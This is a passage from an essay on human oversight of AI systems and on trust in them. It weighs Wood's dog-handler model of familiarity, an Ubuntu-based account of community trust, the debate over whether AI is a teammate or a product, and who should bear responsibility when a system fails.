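Wood mainly borrows the idea of familiarity from dog handling. A handler can sense that a dog is about to misbehave even when unable to explain why, much as a tank commander notices that something is wrong with the vehicle. Wood therefore proposes that handlers work with an AI system from its training onwards. They would study its training data, watch its mistakes and try to make it fail, then accompany it in use and help with repairs and retraining.

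Wood leaves out other parts of the relationship. A dog may make a mistake out of fear, while an AI system may fail because someone tampered with its data, and a fault in networked systems can spread to many machines at once. Strong attachment is also unwelcome. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot that was supposed to keep soldiers out of danger.

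The proposal would redefine human oversight as the ability to predict failures, not only to stop them. The AI Act already requires trained overseers, but Wood would give them practice with the particular system they oversee. A test could check how well they predict its failures. Suppose a system fails in 10 of 50 test scenarios, and its handler has to name the likely failures beforehand. A handler who names 15 scenarios, including 8 of the 10 failures, has predicted 80% of them. Choosing 15 scenarios at random would catch about 3. Repeating the test after an update would show whether the handler can still predict the system's failures.

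This model is hard to apply to ordinary products. A hospital usually buys a finished system, so its doctors can't be present when the system is trained, though they could spend a trial period looking for weaknesses. Familiarity can also make people careless. Wood argues that familiarity gives handlers more reliable "gut feelings" but reports no experiment that tests this.

Wood also makes the handler responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for a dog. Wood gives handlers the power to halt a strike and a say in retraining, so it is fair to hold them responsible when they ignore a known weakness. But it is unfair when the cause is poisoned data that they had no way to detect. The developer and the commander who chose the system need to share responsibility, or the handler becomes another moral crumple zone.

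### Trust as a moral relationship with a community

Ubuntu is an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, use it to criticise the European approach, which they say treats trust as something developers can design and certify. In their view, trust grows between people over time and involves duties on both sides. They propose four principles:

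- Communitarianism: a system should benefit the whole community, especially marginalised groups, and the community should share in the main decisions.
- Respect for others: developers should respect everyone's dignity and seek collective as well as individual consent.
- Integrity: developers should be honest and do what is right even where the law does not require it.
- Design publicity: developers should explain from the start what a system is for, which values it reflects and why they built it that way.

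Amugongo and colleagues apply these principles to a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers first discuss how to balance quick treatment against the risk of resistant bacteria. Together they decide which patient records are needed and what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays. Testers then check whether someone could get unnecessary antibiotics by describing false symptoms. Once the system is in use, a dashboard shows doctors how often it fails, and developers can return to an earlier version after a bad update.

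If the system suggests the wrong drug and a patient is harmed, the team responsible must admit the failure, investigate it and work to repair the damage. This goes further than the 2019 guidelines, whose accountability requirement includes redress. The patient may receive compensation while the doctors still don't know what went wrong or whether it will happen again.

The principles would also strengthen consultation, which the guidelines place under diversity and fairness, by giving communities a share in decisions. But someone has to speak for the community, and a village council might approve the use of health records that one resident wants to keep private. Amugongo and colleagues want collective consent to go beyond individual consent, and in the antibiotics example patients keep control over how others reuse their data. Collective approval should therefore be required in addition to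 the resident's own choice.

Reciprocity needs similar care. Amugongo and colleagues expect the person who trusts to accept some vulnerability, but a patient is already far more vulnerable than a software company. They also recognise that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination can have good reasons to distrust AI. The company should therefore act first, for example by publishing its failures before it asks for more data.

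Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measures of trust for evaluating their approach. An auditor could still compare the community's requests with the final design and ask developers to explain any they rejected. After a failure, the auditor could record how long the team took to admit it, whether the team fixed the cause, and whether the people affected thought the response was adequate.

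### Teammate or designed product

The proposals differ on what kind of thing an AI system is. Wood wants handlers to see it as a partner, whether or not it is really an agent. Shneiderman denies that computers can be teammates. Evans, Robbins and Bryson, whom Wood cites as critics of the collaborative view, hold that AI is a designed product and that talk of partnership hides who is responsible.

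The case for "teammate" is partly functional. A person and a system that depend on each other's work and adjust to each other face some of the same problems as human colleagues. The programmer and the agent need to know who runs the tests, regardless of what the agent is. This argument supports principles about coordination, but not every principle of teamwork. Research on human teams also assumes that members can share blame and care about success, and the participants' trouble with effort and rewards shows where the comparison fails.

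Wood also makes the practical argument that people who think of an opaque system as a hammer may forget that it can act unexpectedly, while people who think of it as something like a dog will stay alert. This is plausible, but the effect could also be the opposite. The Microsoft employees felt no need to check a trusted colleague's work, and a label that encouraged the same attitude towards an AI agent would increase automation bias. An experiment could settle this by giving two groups the same system under different names and counting how many planted errors each group finds.

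The opposing argument about responsibility is strong. If an AI accounts agent pays the wrong supplier, saying "the team made a mistake" leaves out the manager who gave the agent access to payments and the company that built it. Earp and colleagues point out that human subordinates are expected to refuse unlawful orders and answer for their choices. Developers can train an AI system to refuse some orders, but the system can't lose a licence or pay damages.

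However, calling the AI a "tool" can also hide responsibility, since a manufacturer could say that the clerk misused it. Neither word determines who should answer for the payment, so a company should record who set the permissions, who could change them and who had time to check the result.

Critics of partnership can also argue that a product serves its owner. A human colleague works for an employer too, but can object, resign or warn a co-worker. An AI agent may follow instructions from its provider or the employer, and the person working with it may not know what they are. This is a good reason to disclose the instructions, even to people who are happy to call the agent a teammate.

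In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) proposes that people should be able to negotiate whether and how an AI agent takes on the role of teammate, and that they should always know whether a contribution came from a person or a machine. This offers a way to use the word "teammate" without settling the dispute over it. For example, a team could let an agent draft its reports but give it no vote in meetings.

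### Whether machines can be trusted

A related philosophical objection is that people can rely on machines but can't trust them. On this view, trusting someone involves believing that they have goodwill towards you and a moral commitment to what you have entrusted to them, as well as expecting them to perform well. A friend who reveals your secret betrays you, while a shelf that collapses has only failed. If AI systems have no goodwill and can't take moral responsibility, people can only rely on them, as they do on a shelf, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" is confused.

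The objection depends on what "trust" means. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that philosophers often focus on the moral conditions of trust, while computer scientists tend to treat it as something they can model and adjust. Wood draws on research that divides trust into four parts. Two of them, capability and reliability, concern performance, and the objection does not apply to them. The other two, sincerity and ethics, are moral. For example, a weapon that always hits its target but takes no account of nearby civilians is capable and reliable, but not ethical.

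The objection has more force against moral trust. Wood notes that people trust each other although human minds are opaque, and concludes that trust does not require transparency. But people have other grounds for trusting a human stranger, such as shared experience and the penalties for cheating. These are mostly missing with an AI system, so opacity matters more. For example, a companion AI's statement that it cares about the user is poor evidence that it does, even if the companion is well designed.

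The premise that AI has no goodwill may not always be true. Earp and colleagues assume that current and near-future systems are not sentient, and philosophers disagree about whether goodwill would require sentience. Official guidelines don't need to settle this, because the people behind an AI system can have goodwill and answer for what they do. Tielman and colleagues describe an account in which trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep to a set of "contracts", which the developer is obliged to honour. The European requirements can serve as such contracts. So if a widower's companion app reveals his secrets, he can reasonably feel betrayed by the company, even if the app is only a machine.

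This also limits what a buyer can learn from a "trustworthy AI" certificate. The certificate can show that a system passed certain tests, but moral trust needs evidence about the provider, such as whether it reported earlier failures and kept its promises about data.

### What survives on either view

Several of the proposed principles are useful whether AI is a teammate or a product, though for different reasons.

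| Principle | Reason if AI is a teammate | Reason if AI is a product |
|---|---|---|
| State the system's role | Colleagues need to know each other's jobs | Users need to know what they are buying |
| Share knowledge of tasks and weaknesses | Members can cover for each other | Operators can avoid unsafe uses |
| Practise together, and again after updates | The team has to learn to work together | Operators need training on each version |
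| Measure joint results and human learning | The team should help its members improve | Safe use depends on the operator's skill |
| Repair the damage after failure | Colleagues need grounds to work together again | The provider owes this to its customers |

Mutual adjustment still makes sense as a requirement on how people and AI systems work together. A company can give a worker time to learn, and change a system that learns badly, without deciding whether the worker and the system are colleagues. Reciprocity still applies between people, so a hospital that asks patients for data owes them honesty about how it uses the data and a share in the benefits.

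Other ideas depend on AI being much more like a person. They include loyalty to the system, rewards for its effort and a duty to forgive its mistakes. The riskiest is letting an AI system take part of the blame, because a company could use that to reduce its own share. Even a firm that lists an agent on its staff chart should name a person responsible for each decision the agent can make.
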